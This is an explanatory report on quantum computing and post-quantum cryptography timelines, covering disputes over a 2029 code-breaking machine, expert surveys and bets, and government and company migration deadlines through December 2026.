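If Google had published its circuits on 31 March, outsiders would have had a design of this quality two months earlier. That is less than the 90 days Heninger describes as normal practice. Kobeissi estimates that moving one organisation to post-quantum cryptography takes 18 to 36 months, so two months is at most a ninth of the time needed.

Even that overstates the benefit, because nobody could have used the circuits in April or May. To stop an attack, the secret would have had to last until somebody had a large enough machine. It lasted two months, and it would have needed to last 33 even if such a machine appeared at the very start of 2029, which would be early by most estimates.

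The secret also lasted at most two months. Schrottenloher was the first to publish, but someone else could have worked out the design in April and kept quiet. Intelligence agencies, for example, have good reasons to study this problem and wouldn't have any reason to announce what they found.

Secrecy seems even less useful against the likely owners of the first machines. A government or company that can build a quantum computer with hundreds of thousands of working qubits can surely employ a few specialists in quantum algorithms. One researcher, working from public papers, needed two months for the part that Google hid, while building the machine will take large teams many years. Hiding the circuits might have held back a less skilled attacker who later rented or stole time on a machine, but only if no one else had published a design by then.

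Announcing the improvement probably led outsiders to match it sooner than silence would have, given Gidney's account of why hidden results attract rivals. Gidney had the improvement for about ten months before Google announced it, and no outsider published anything to match it in that time. After the announcement, a match took two months. One case can't prove that the announcement sped things up, since Schrottenloher might have reached the same design in June anyway.

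While the circuits were secret, the proof gave outsiders a reason besides Google's reputation to believe the component figures. It did so from mid-April, when Google fixed the checking program, until 1 June. Schrottenloher, a researcher who rejected secrecy, then released an open design that made the proof largely redundant. Anybody could now examine a circuit of almost the same size, which is better confirmation than the proof offered.

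Gidney concludes that the benefits of withholding the method were "negligible" and the costs many, and that "we should just publish openly". The dates support his view of the benefits. But the costs in this case also look small. Google corrected a faulty program within weeks, some effort was duplicated, and there was no known harm.

### The risk of silence

A company could equally take Gidney's objections as a reason to publish everything or to publish nothing. A laboratory that never mentions its result attracts no rivals, gives them no target and doesn't reveal who would be worth threatening. Ivezic expects corporate lawyers and national security officials to conclude from Google's two months that companies should publish nothing. Ivezic has heard that at least two companies are already withholding results, but says these rumours are unverified and the argument doesn't depend on them.

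History gives some support to the idea that unannounced secrets last longer. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. IBM discovered a powerful general method of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the method independently in the late 1980s. Outsiders took years rather than weeks to rediscover each secret.

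Withholding results would deprive defenders of the information they most need. Cloudflare, Valsorda and Symbolic Software all changed their advice because two teams published estimates in March, which they couldn't have done if the results had stayed secret. Ivezic also worries that if everyone knows the best results are secret, a company making fraudulent quantum claims can say that the authorities won't let it show its evidence. Ivezic proposes demanding a demonstration, such as a valid signature made with a key that the claimant never received. That would expose a fraud, but it wouldn't help anyone check an estimate like Google's, which describes a machine nobody has built. Ivezic runs a consultancy that helps organisations prepare for quantum attacks, so predicting a dangerous blackout in published research also serves Ivezic's commercial interests.

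Anthropic followed an approach closer to Heninger's with its lattice papers in November, briefing cryptographers privately before it published. The main paper's title still leaked during the two-week embargo. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Charles Hoskinson, one of those briefed, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to help guess the title, and recovered it before the official announcement. The leak did little harm because Anthropic was about to publish anyway.

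## The dispute over whether 2029 is realistic

Published estimates describe how large a code-breaking quantum computer would have to be, but not when somebody will build one. Reactions to the March papers often treated three questions as one: whether the estimates are right, whether such a machine could exist by about 2029, and whether organisations should replace their cryptography now. A person can consistently answer yes to some of these and no to others.

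In April, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed Google's 2029 deadline in *Google wants to transition to post quantum cryptography by 2029* (2026), but did not expect "a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year". He liked the deadline because it encourages crypto-agility, the ability to swap one cryptographic method for another without rebuilding the system around it. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected under the post that moving everybody to post-quantum methods alone is the opposite of agile, since several proposed methods have already failed. Robinson has a point, because a company that builds ML-DSA permanently into its products would meet the deadline and be no more agile than before. Agility is also a reason to start at any time, so it doesn't favour 2029 over 2032.

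Schneier had been more dismissive in the past. When researchers estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take 317 million physical qubits in an hour or 13 million in a day, he wrote "Not even remotely soon" in *Breaking 256-bit Elliptic Curve Encryption with a Quantum Computer*. In March, Google assumed the same error rate, speed and reaction time as those researchers, but estimated that the task would take under 500,000 qubits and about 20 minutes. That qubit count is more than 600 times smaller than the older one-hour figure, so the older estimate no longer supports Schneier's judgement.

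### What laboratories have not yet shown

Jeff Thompson, the Princeton physicist who called many of Oratomic's assumptions untested, also told Ostrovsky that it is "very easy" to shrink the machine on paper "if you just assume better qubits." The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends heavily on how often they fail, so assuming a slightly optimistic error rate can make the estimated machine much smaller. Thompson runs Logiqal, a competitor, and has a motive to play down Oratomic's work. But Logiqal also builds computers out of atoms, so Thompson gains nothing by making the whole approach look hopeless.

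Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, which had no part in the research, told Physics World that Oratomic's small, slow design mostly combines things that leading laboratories have shown to work separately (*New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, 2026). She said the faster design relies on "more speculative assumptions that need future innovation".

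Oratomic's smallest machine would need almost three years to break one elliptic-curve key, so an attack started on the first day of 2029 would finish near the end of 2031. An atom-based attack that starts and finishes in 2029 would need one of the larger machines, and one of those, the ten-day version, depends on future innovation.

Samuel Jaques, whose chart of quantum hardware many specialists use, is undecided about the same point. His chart is based on the usual error-correcting code for flat chips. Oratomic's design relies on newer, denser codes, called high-rate codes, and Jaques writes that the picture "changes dramatically" if they work out. Superconducting chips can't easily use these codes because their qubits stay in one place. Harry Zhou of MIT told Physics World that this could change, but he was speaking of a time more than ten years away. To break codes by 2029, Google would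 therefore probably need close to the full half a million qubits.

None of these physicists found a mistake in the arithmetic. Their doubts are about whether anyone can build the hardware that the arithmetic assumes.

### Robert Hansen's post to GnuPG users

The most sweeping doubts came from outside physics. Users of GnuPG, a free program for encrypting and signing files and email, had been discussing post-quantum cryptography on their mailing list. On 13 April, Robert J. Hansen, a computer scientist with decades of experience, sent them a long reply titled *Thoughts on PQC* (Hansen, 2026). He told them not to treat him as an authority, saying he was still lost himself, though much less than they were.

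Hansen's main argument is about infrastructure. Aaronson had compared the present moment to 1943, shortly before the first nuclear explosion. Hansen replied that the bomb also needed new ways of producing plutonium and new switches, detonators, explosives and mathematics. He wrote that quantum laboratories build the equivalent from scratch for each machine and carry very little over to the next. He doesn't think this can continue unless someone shows a real return on the money.

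His history can also support the other side. The first nuclear chain reaction took place in December 1942 and the first explosion in July 1945, so the United States developed everything on Hansen's list in under three years. It did so with wartime powers and an enormous budget, which no quantum company has. The claim that little carries over also seems too strong, at least for IBM. According to *The road to quantum safety runs through the IT department and supply*, an article by IBM in GovInsider, the company runs quantum data centres and is installing systems at research institutions. Investors had put $775 million into Oratomic by October, which shows that they are willing to wait for a return, though they may not get one.

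Hansen's argument about hype is stronger. The year before, the head of a quantum start-up had said that RSA-2048 would fall within two years. Hansen calculated that for that to happen, the capability of quantum computers would have to double every 38 days. That is about 19 doublings, or a 600,000-fold improvement, over two years.

The same calculation gives a less absurd answer for Google. Its Willow processor has 105 qubits, and reaching 500,000 would take about 12 doublings, or one every three to four months between the March paper and the end of 2029. That is still very fast, and all the qubits would have to remain accurate as the chip grew. Babbush and colleagues warn against expecting smooth growth, because progress comes from overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. A laboratory can be stuck on one obstacle for years and then move quickly.

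Hansen also complained that companies publicise preprints before anyone has reviewed them. He wanted to hear about a preprint after someone like Scott Aaronson had commented on it. Aaronson had commented on both papers on 1 April, twelve days before Hansen's post. The post doesn't discuss the calculations in either paper.

Hansen ended with what he called "a wild guess", a 1 per cent chance of a really major advance in practical quantum computing by 2035. A code-breaking machine would surely count as such an advance, so on his view its chance is at most 1 per cent. He still found the figure uncomfortable and worth sober thought. Hansen is about as sceptical as anyone in this dispute, and his figure matches the 1 per cent that Valsorda set as the limit for waiting.

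### The argument from tiny numbers

An older objection is that quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers. A 2023 post on the blog Computational Complexity argued for judging them by factoring because hard examples are easy to generate, anyone can understand the task, and RSA's security depends on factoring being hard. The post suggested that researchers avoid this measure because the results are poor, with 21 the largest number factored at the time.

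Gidney does not accept even the factoring of 21 as a genuine result. Factoring 21 takes about 100 times as many gates as factoring 15, which a quantum machine first did in 2001, so errors must be about 100 times rarer. The 2001 machine was also a type with known scaling problems.

Westerbaan's reply that error correction has a large fixed overhead is based on how errors build up. On today's best hardware, each gate fails about once in 1,000 uses.

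| Gates in a row | Chance of a run without errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 70 million (Google's attack) | Effectively none |

Without error correction, a laboratory stays near the top of this table, and its factoring record barely improves. Error correction removes that limit, but because of the fixed overhead, the laboratory at first uses a great deal of resources without factoring anything.

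After that, extra reliability takes fairly few additional qubits. Under the usual rule of thumb for flat chips, if physical errors are ten times rarer than the level at which correction begins to help, using about 2.4 times as many physical qubits per logical qubit makes logical errors roughly 1,000 times rarer. The machine can then run about 1,000 times as many gates. The gates needed to factor a number grow with roughly the cube of its length, so that is enough gates for a number ten times as long. The record could therefore stay the same for decades and then rise suddenly.

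Westerbaan (2026), in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat, why haven’t they factored*, concludes that anyone who waits for factoring records will be too late. By the time a quantum computer factors a 32-bit number, which has at most ten digits, "we're uncomfortably close to Q-day already". This may be somewhat overstated, because longer numbers need more logical qubits, and a machine for 2,048 bits would have to be many times larger than one for 32 bits. How soon the larger machine followed would depend on how quickly the laboratory could add qubits to a working design, which nobody has yet had a chance to test.

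Aaronson compared the objection to dismissing the Apollo programme in 1967 because no astronaut had travelled even a tenth of the way to the moon. He asked doubters to explain instead why error correction should fail beyond a certain size. That is a reasonable request, but Apollo succeeded, and a project that was going to fail would also have had no results to show at that stage.

Small records can also exaggerate progress. In 2026 the organisers of a contest defended an entry that had attacked a very short elliptic-curve key on public quantum hardware, calling it a 512-fold jump over the previous demonstration. Gidney (2026) replied that the quantum computer had to contribute something of value and that the entry would have produced the same result in 1996. So the lack of a factoring record is poor evidence against 2029, but Gidney and Westerbaan's explanations for it give no reason to expect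 a code-breaking machine by then, and are consistent with the first one arriving in 2045.

### Aaronson's second-hand warning

The best-known case for about 2029 relies on other people's estimates. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, posted on 29 April, Aaronson (2026) wrote that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction had told him that a machine able to break the cryptography in use "ought to be possible by around 2029". He trusts their judgement on those subjects more than his own. He added that they might be too optimistic and wrote "I'm not a timing guy", then told readers to start switching to quantum-resistant cryptography and not to complain later that he had failed to warn them.

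It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Aaronson names nobody, and the people best placed to judge the hardware often work for companies that are competing to build it. "Possible" may mean a one-in-ten chance or better than even. But he has spent two decades telling people that quantum claims were exaggerated. In a post on 7 April he compared himself to a man whose neighbours ask every week whether he has seen any wolves. He always says no, and when he finally points to one, they accuse him of crying wolf.

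Aaronson changed his view mainly because of hardware progress before the March papers. In late 2025, he noted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (Aaronson, 2025) that several kinds of hardware now had two-qubit gates with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. He had begun to take company plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. When the March papers appeared, he guessed that they might save "maybe a year". A mistake in either paper might therefore push back the hardware specialists' date by a year or so, but most of their reasons for it would remain.

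Aaronson also reported that the companies don't intend to slow down to give defenders time. They argue that mostly American firms should build a code-breaking quantum computer in the open before Chinese or Russian intelligence builds one in secret, and that many organisations won't act until something dramatic happens. Aaronson asked whether this reasoning was suspiciously convenient but didn't answer. If his account is correct, defenders can't count on the companies to delay Q-Day by holding back.

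### IBM's remark and IBM's plan

Michael Osborne, the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, went a little further in a LinkedIn article after the papers came out. According to Cloudflare, he could not rule out "moonshot attacks" on high-value targets as early as 2029. The phrase suggests an expensive one-off effort against a single important key. Not ruling out such attacks is a much weaker claim than predicting them, and Cloudflare's description of Osborne as "more pessimistic" than Google obscures the difference.

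IBM does not plan to have a large enough machine by 2029. Osborne spoke at a security event in Singapore on 30 April, and GovInsider gives IBM's targets as 200 logical qubits by 2029 and about 2,000 by 2033. Google's attack needs about 1,200. If IBM met both targets and its qubit count grew by the same percentage each year between them, it would pass 1,200 in about 2032. A code-breaking machine in 2029 would have to come from somebody well ahead of IBM's plan, or from a design that IBM isn't pursuing, such as Oratomic's.

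IBM's general message is vaguer. Its *Quantum computers are speeding towards cryptographic relevancy* says that error-corrected machines "could begin approaching cryptographic relevance by the end of the decade", which could still leave them years short of it. The same page advertises IBM's consulting on the move to post-quantum cryptography. IBM also sells quantum computers, and an early date helps both businesses.

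### The survey behind the 39 per cent

TIME reported that a 2025 survey had found a 39 per cent chance of dangerous quantum computers within a decade. That is about the midpoint of the ten-year range in a yearly survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which put the chance at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen.

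There is a range because the experts chose broad bands, such as 30 to 70 per cent. The average is 28 per cent if every answer is taken at the bottom of its band, and 49 per cent if every answer is taken at the top. The experts differed from each other far more than that. Six put the ten-year chance above 70 per cent and seven put it at 5 per cent or less, according to a review by Ivezic (2026) that is also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

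A ten-year figure is of little direct use for judging 2029. If the risk were the same each year, a 39 per cent chance over ten years would mean about an 18 per cent chance in the first four. The true chance for those years is probably lower, because that is when the machines will be furthest from the capability they need.

In other ways, the survey understates the chance that a quantum computer will break an important key. It asked only about a computer that could factor RSA-2048 within 24 hours, but elliptic-curve keys take fewer resources to break. A machine that needed ten days for each key would not count either, although its owner could do great damage with it. The experts also answered before the March papers and the "Pinnacle" estimate for RSA appeared.

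The survey also has weaknesses that could bias it in either direction. The number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26. Ivezic points out that with so few, two or three people choosing a different band can noticeably change the average. Some of the rise in the higher reading of the ten-year chance, from 34 to 49 per cent in a single year, may be noise. None of the 26 was based in China. They include Peter Shor and other leading researchers, but people who have devoted their careers to quantum computers may be inclined to think the machines will work.

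### Bets and other dates

The analyst firm GQI estimates in Quantum Computing Report's *Q Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface executive summary* that the first break of a 256-bit elliptic curve will most likely come in 2032, with a "reasonable worst case" three years away. These dates are for attacks that can be carried out slowly, such as decrypting previously recorded data.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has long worked on post-quantum methods, had given similar dates before the papers appeared. In April, Bernstein (2026) recalled his 2023 slides, in which he gave even odds of a secret quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 by 2029 and of a public one doing so by 2032. He also warned in the slides that forecasters tend to ignore improvements in algorithms. The March papers support that warning, but they don't establish whether his dates are right.

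Bernstein has bet that a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 before 2050. He accepted a challenge that another cryptographer, John Mattsson (2023), posted to NIST's mailing list under the title *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050*. If Mattsson wins, no quantum computer will have broken RSA-2048 by 2029 or 2035 either. But about $2,000 is a small stake for a 27-year bet, and Mattsson offered it when the best-known estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was still 20 million qubits.

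Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda have a more recent wager on whether quantum computers will break today's encryption before mathematicians break its lattice-based replacement. Hall, who put $1,500 behind Valsorda, explains these terms in *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*. The bet runs to the end of 2040, but because it is about which happens first, Green could win it without doubting that a code-breaking machine will exist by then.

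Set side by side, the forecasts conflict less than the headlines about them, because they cover different events:

| Who | What the forecast covers | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's contacts | A machine able to break cryptography now in use | Possible by around 2029 |
| Osborne of IBM | Costly attacks on a few valuable targets | Not ruled out as early as 2029 |
| Bernstein | A secret machine breaks RSA-2048 | 50% by 2029 |
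| Bernstein | A public machine breaks RSA-2048 | 50% by 2032 |
| Quantum Computing Report | A slow attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve | Most likely 2032 |
| Mosca and Piani's experts | RSA-2048 in under 24 hours | 28–49% within ten years |
| Hansen | Any really major advance | 1% by 2035 |

Only Bernstein gives even odds of a code-breaking machine by 2029, and only for one built in secret. The others who mention 2029 call it possible or a bad case. On the public evidence, a code-breaking machine by 2029 is unlikely, but the chance is too high for a bank to ignore.

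### Hardware results that would change the odds

Hardware news after April did little to settle whether 2029 is realistic. The Tsinghua group did not run a calculation with its 11,000 atoms, and the US agencies reported no advance in quantum hardware in their December warning.

Thompson's and Violaris's objections would be mostly answered if a laboratory ran Oratomic's kind of error correction on thousands of atoms at once, with errors as rare as the paper assumes. A larger array of idle atoms should do little to answer them. Hansen's objections would weaken if a company built several copies of one error-corrected machine and then a larger model without starting again.

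For either kind of hardware, the most informative number is how many logical operations a machine can run in a row. In April, Ivezic put the record at roughly 10,000, compared with at least 70 million for Google's attack. A run of a million would close a large part of that gap, regardless of what numbers the machine could factor.

Other results would make 2029 look much less likely. Error correction is useful only if adding physical qubits keeps improving the logical ones. It did on Google's Willow chip, where the largest logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. If larger versions stopped improving, perhaps because many qubits failed at the same moment, the estimates in both papers would be too low. A company that will break a key in 2029 should also be running long calculations on hundreds of logical qubits by the end of 2028. If nobody has shown anything close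 to that by then, a public machine in 2029 is very improbable.

Public results can't rule out a secret quantum computer, so they can't fully reassure someone who worries mainly about intelligence agencies. According to Ivezic, most of the 22 survey respondents who answered a question about hidden research thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more.

An organisation that waits for these results before deciding whether to migrate also risks finishing late. If the work takes 18 to 36 months, as Kobeissi estimates, an organisation that waited until the end of 2028 would finish between mid-2030 and the end of 2031.

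## Government and company deadlines after the papers

Governments and companies have to decide when to stop relying on the cryptography that a code-breaking quantum computer would break, though nobody knows when one will exist. By early December 2026, their deadlines ranged from the start of 2027 to 2035. The dates are hard to compare because some apply to a whole government, some to a single company, and some only to the most important systems. Few were direct responses to the March papers.

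### The US plan for 2035

The American plan dates from September 2022, when NSA (2022) announced CNSA 2.0, a list of quantum-resistant methods for national security systems, the networks that hold classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. Owners of these systems were to finish switching by 2035, in line with a memorandum from President Biden, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). NIST later set the same year in its draft plan for disallowing the old public-key methods. According to CyberScoop, the date was distant because the threat was long-term and nobody could say for certain when a code-breaking machine would arrive.

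In December 2025, months before the Google and Oratomic papers, the Department of War told every part of the Pentagon to move rapidly to post-quantum cryptography. Executive Gov, a news site for federal contractors, attributes the directive to advances in quantum information science.

### Google's target of 2029

On 25 March 2026, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google's security staff announced that Google would complete its own move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, describes this as a year earlier than the widely held 2030 deadline. Google cannot impose the date on others, but specialists took the date seriously. Valsorda and Westerbaan both treated it as a sign that Google was worried about an early Q-Day.

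Google announced its deadline six days before it published its paper, but it may already have been reacting to the result. Gidney had found the improvement about ten months earlier, and Schmieg knew several of the paper's authors. Google has not explained publicly how much the unpublished result affected its choice of date. Counting the deadline and the paper as two separate warnings may therefore mean counting the same evidence twice.

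Mascellino (2026) writes in *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* that Google warned in March that a code-breaking machine could arrive as early as 2029. This seems to mistake the 2029 deadline for a forecast.

### The executive order of June

The Trump administration had been considering a deadline earlier than 2035. CyberScoop attributes this to the risk that foreign states were recording encrypted data and to recent advances in quantum computing. On 22 June President Trump signed two executive orders, one calling for a "national effort" to build a useful quantum computer and the other setting deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing*).

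Matishak and Martin report that the second order gives agencies until 2030 to change key exchange on their high-value assets and high-impact systems, until 2031 to change digital signatures on the same systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else. High-value assets and high-impact systems are, roughly, those whose failure or exposure would do the government the most damage.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. This contradicts Matishak and Martin's more detailed account, in which the 2030 deadline covers only one kind of cryptography on the most important systems. That narrower deadline may explain Otto's mistake.

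The gap between the 2030 and 2031 deadlines seems to conflict with Westerbaan's argument that forged identity becomes the greater danger once Q-Day is close. The order may allow the extra year because the later job is harder. But if a code-breaking machine appeared in 2030, an agency that had met every deadline so far could still have systems that accepted forged signatures. Less important federal systems could remain exposed for years. Quantum Computing Report's most likely date for the first break of an elliptic-curve key is 2032, three years before the order's last deadline.

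The timetable for important systems is demanding but may be achievable. Even if "by 2030" means by 1 January 2030, agencies had 42 months from the signing of the order, and Kobeissi allows up to 36 months for one organisation to migrate. But large departments run many separate systems, some with equipment that nobody can update.

On 25 June the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies to migrate to quantum-proof encryption in phases and to send it a plan (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

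It is unclear whether the March papers affected these dates. They came out twelve weeks before the order, and officials could easily have read them, especially as both teams had spoken to the government before publishing. But Kelley (2026), in *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*, calls the orders "long-awaited", which suggests that work on them began before the papers came out. According to Kelley, the orders' defensive purpose is to protect infrastructure from a fault-tolerant quantum computer, meaning one that corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations. The 2022 plan already had this purpose.

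### Google Cloud's roadmap and the G7's advice

Google's March deadline set a single year for the whole company. On 12 August Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, published a roadmap with earlier dates for parts of the work. Mascellino reports that Google Cloud aims to deal with the "harvest now, decrypt later" threat by the end of 2027. By the end of 2028, it plans to protect signatures against forgery and rebuild its key management so that it can replace cryptographic methods more easily.

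Google had already finished protecting its internal traffic in 2025, and customers' programs could use a hybrid of old and new key exchange when they contacted Google's services. Customers could also create and use ML-KEM and ML-DSA keys in Google's key-storage service. Google's login and permissions system and the protected hardware that stores customers' most sensitive keys would both interest an attacker who could forge an administrator's login, but their quantum-safe versions are due only in 2028.

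Google's 2029 schedule has two exceptions. Some physical components may take longer because Google will partly rely on replacing equipment as it wears out. Customers also have to update their own software and manage their own keys, so a shop that rents servers from Google could still be using old cryptography after Google has met every target.

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued advice in September. Fadilpašić (2026), in *G7 tells businesses to get ready for quantum cybersecurity threats*, summarizes it as a call to start preparing now. The G7 cannot make businesses follow it, and a call to start now doesn't specify whether to finish by 2029 or 2035. The advice matters mainly because a security manager can show it to a board that has been putting off the expense.

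### The statements of 2 December

The warnings on 2 December responded to disclosures by AI companies, not to the two papers. In a joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies named neither the companies nor the methods affected.

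The NSA separately told those who own, run or supply national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto lists the main tasks in its guidance:

- Find every place where a system uses public-key cryptography.
- Modernise the systems that issue and check certificates.
- Decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.
- Move secure connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, with approved settings.

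The NSA suggested that systems that can't switch yet use larger versions of the old methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. A larger RSA key gives little protection against a quantum computer that can already break a 2,048-bit one. The suggestion makes more sense as a defence against ordinary computers, and would be pointless if the agency believed somebody had found a way to break RSA of every size.

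The NSA also gave a reason unrelated to AI, saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. The danger is the same whether the eventual attack uses a quantum computer or new mathematics, and post-quantum key exchange protects against both as long as ML-KEM remains unbroken.

Later the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in a two-sentence statement, which appears in full in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The companies urged everyone to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible and said they were helping organisations do so. They did not give a date or describe an attack.

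It is unusual for eight rivals to sign one statement, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries themselves, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed on them. Google had its own reasons to agree. Adkins (2026) wrote the next day, in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*, that Google had championed the move since 2015. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also rent out computing services, and may gain customers from businesses that don't want to do the work themselves.

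On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical systems, and said that experts should reconsider how long the old methods will remain adequate. NIST also promised a more aggressive timetable for phasing them out, so it may soon replace its draft date of 2035.

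Christopher Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's expression of confidence appears to concern the lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, not the secret discoveries behind the agencies' warning. He thinks NIST should speak for the government on civilian cryptography because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. In this case, though, the NSA had provided most of the useful technical detail.

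### The two companies' own deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI filled part of that gap on 5 December. They said in their joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the post-quantum standards do not have them. Both companies had expected their own switch to take several more years, but they now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027 and to deal with their most critical systems before then.

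That leaves them less than seven months, while Kobeissi's shortest estimate for a migration is 18 months. They must either have done much of the work already, expect their own AI models to do it unusually quickly, or be planning a narrower migration than Kobeissi had in mind, but outsiders can't tell which.

The companies have seen the evidence and are rushing despite the expense, which suggests that they take it seriously. Their haste is weaker evidence of danger to everyone else, because they have their own reasons to hurry. An AI company has unusually valuable secrets, including its models, and two companies that have just announced a weakness would look foolish if they were slow to fix their own systems.

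Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings, so a bank can't find out which of its systems to replace first. Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government may restrict this research further. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. Reuters also reported that the agency had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continued. Soghoian argues that stopping such research would be unwise and ineffective. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the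 same discoveries.

### Headlines about broken encryption

Some coverage suggested that encryption had already been broken. Simons (2026), in *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems*, asked beneath the headline whether AI had cracked the encryption used by banks and infrastructure. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reported that many observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived. Elon Musk wrote on X that "older protocols are no longer secure".

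The public evidence does not show that current encryption has been broken, and Otto notes that officials did not say it had been. The agencies denied an immediate, widespread threat, and nobody has published a working attack on the cryptography that protects ordinary web traffic. Paoletto's Newsweek headline, which described the warning as about a "Quantum Encryption Threat", is misleading in another way, because the agencies mentioned quantum computers as an existing concern, while the new discoveries came from AI companies.

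Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed the NCSC, which said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use.

Both statements can be true because cryptographers may call a method broken once somebody finds an attack that takes noticeably fewer steps than the designers promised, even if nobody could ever complete the attack. Bruce Schneier included this caution when he wrote in early December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

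The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Suppose a secret discovery cut that to 2<sup>110</sup>. The attack would be about 260,000 times faster, and many cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a computer that ran a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to find one key. A cut to 2<sup>70</sup> steps would be a disaster, because the same computer would find a key in about 20 minutes. The public doesn't know whether the real discovery is like either example, or whether it concerns elliptic curves.

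The agencies' wording does not rule out an immediate attack that isn't widespread, such as one that only a few governments could afford or that worked only on rare keys. Their denial is good evidence that criminals are not about to empty ordinary bank accounts, but weaker evidence that a defence ministry's signing key is safe.

### The experts who urged calm

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, argued that people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian quotes him as saying that the move to post-quantum cryptography is a strategic priority but not a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that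 such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and had surprised him.

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, blamed AI hype and social media for the alarm. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, he said the actual instructions, to list the encryption in use and replace hardware and software, were much more mundane. He welcomed the coordination between the AI companies and the government.

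The government had helped cause the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Rumours had also spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity companies' shares rose. By 5 December a US official was telling reporters, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

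Prince, Valsorda and Schneier were more worried than Joyce, but they disagreed with him more about how to describe the situation than about what to do. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. People who follow his advice or Joyce's will replace both methods, and will differ mainly in how much disruption they accept to do it quickly.

Soghoian worries about that disruption and fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, in which organisations spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999. A hurried migration costs more and can take important systems down. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

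### Which dates came from the papers

Cloudflare's first deadline is the clearest case of one that the March papers changed, because Westerbaan cited both teams' results as reasons for choosing 2029.

| Who set the date, and when | What it covers | Date | Main reason or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 2022 | National security systems | 2035 | Future quantum computers |
| NSA, under CNSA 2.0 | New purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | The NSA's 2022 programme |
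| Google, March 2026 | Google's own systems | 2029 | Set before the papers; role of the unpublished result unknown |
| Cloudflare, April 2026 | Cloudflare's own systems | 2029 | The March papers, among other advances |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Key exchange on important federal systems | 2030 | Future quantum computers; role of the papers unclear |
| The same | Signatures on those systems | 2031 | The same |
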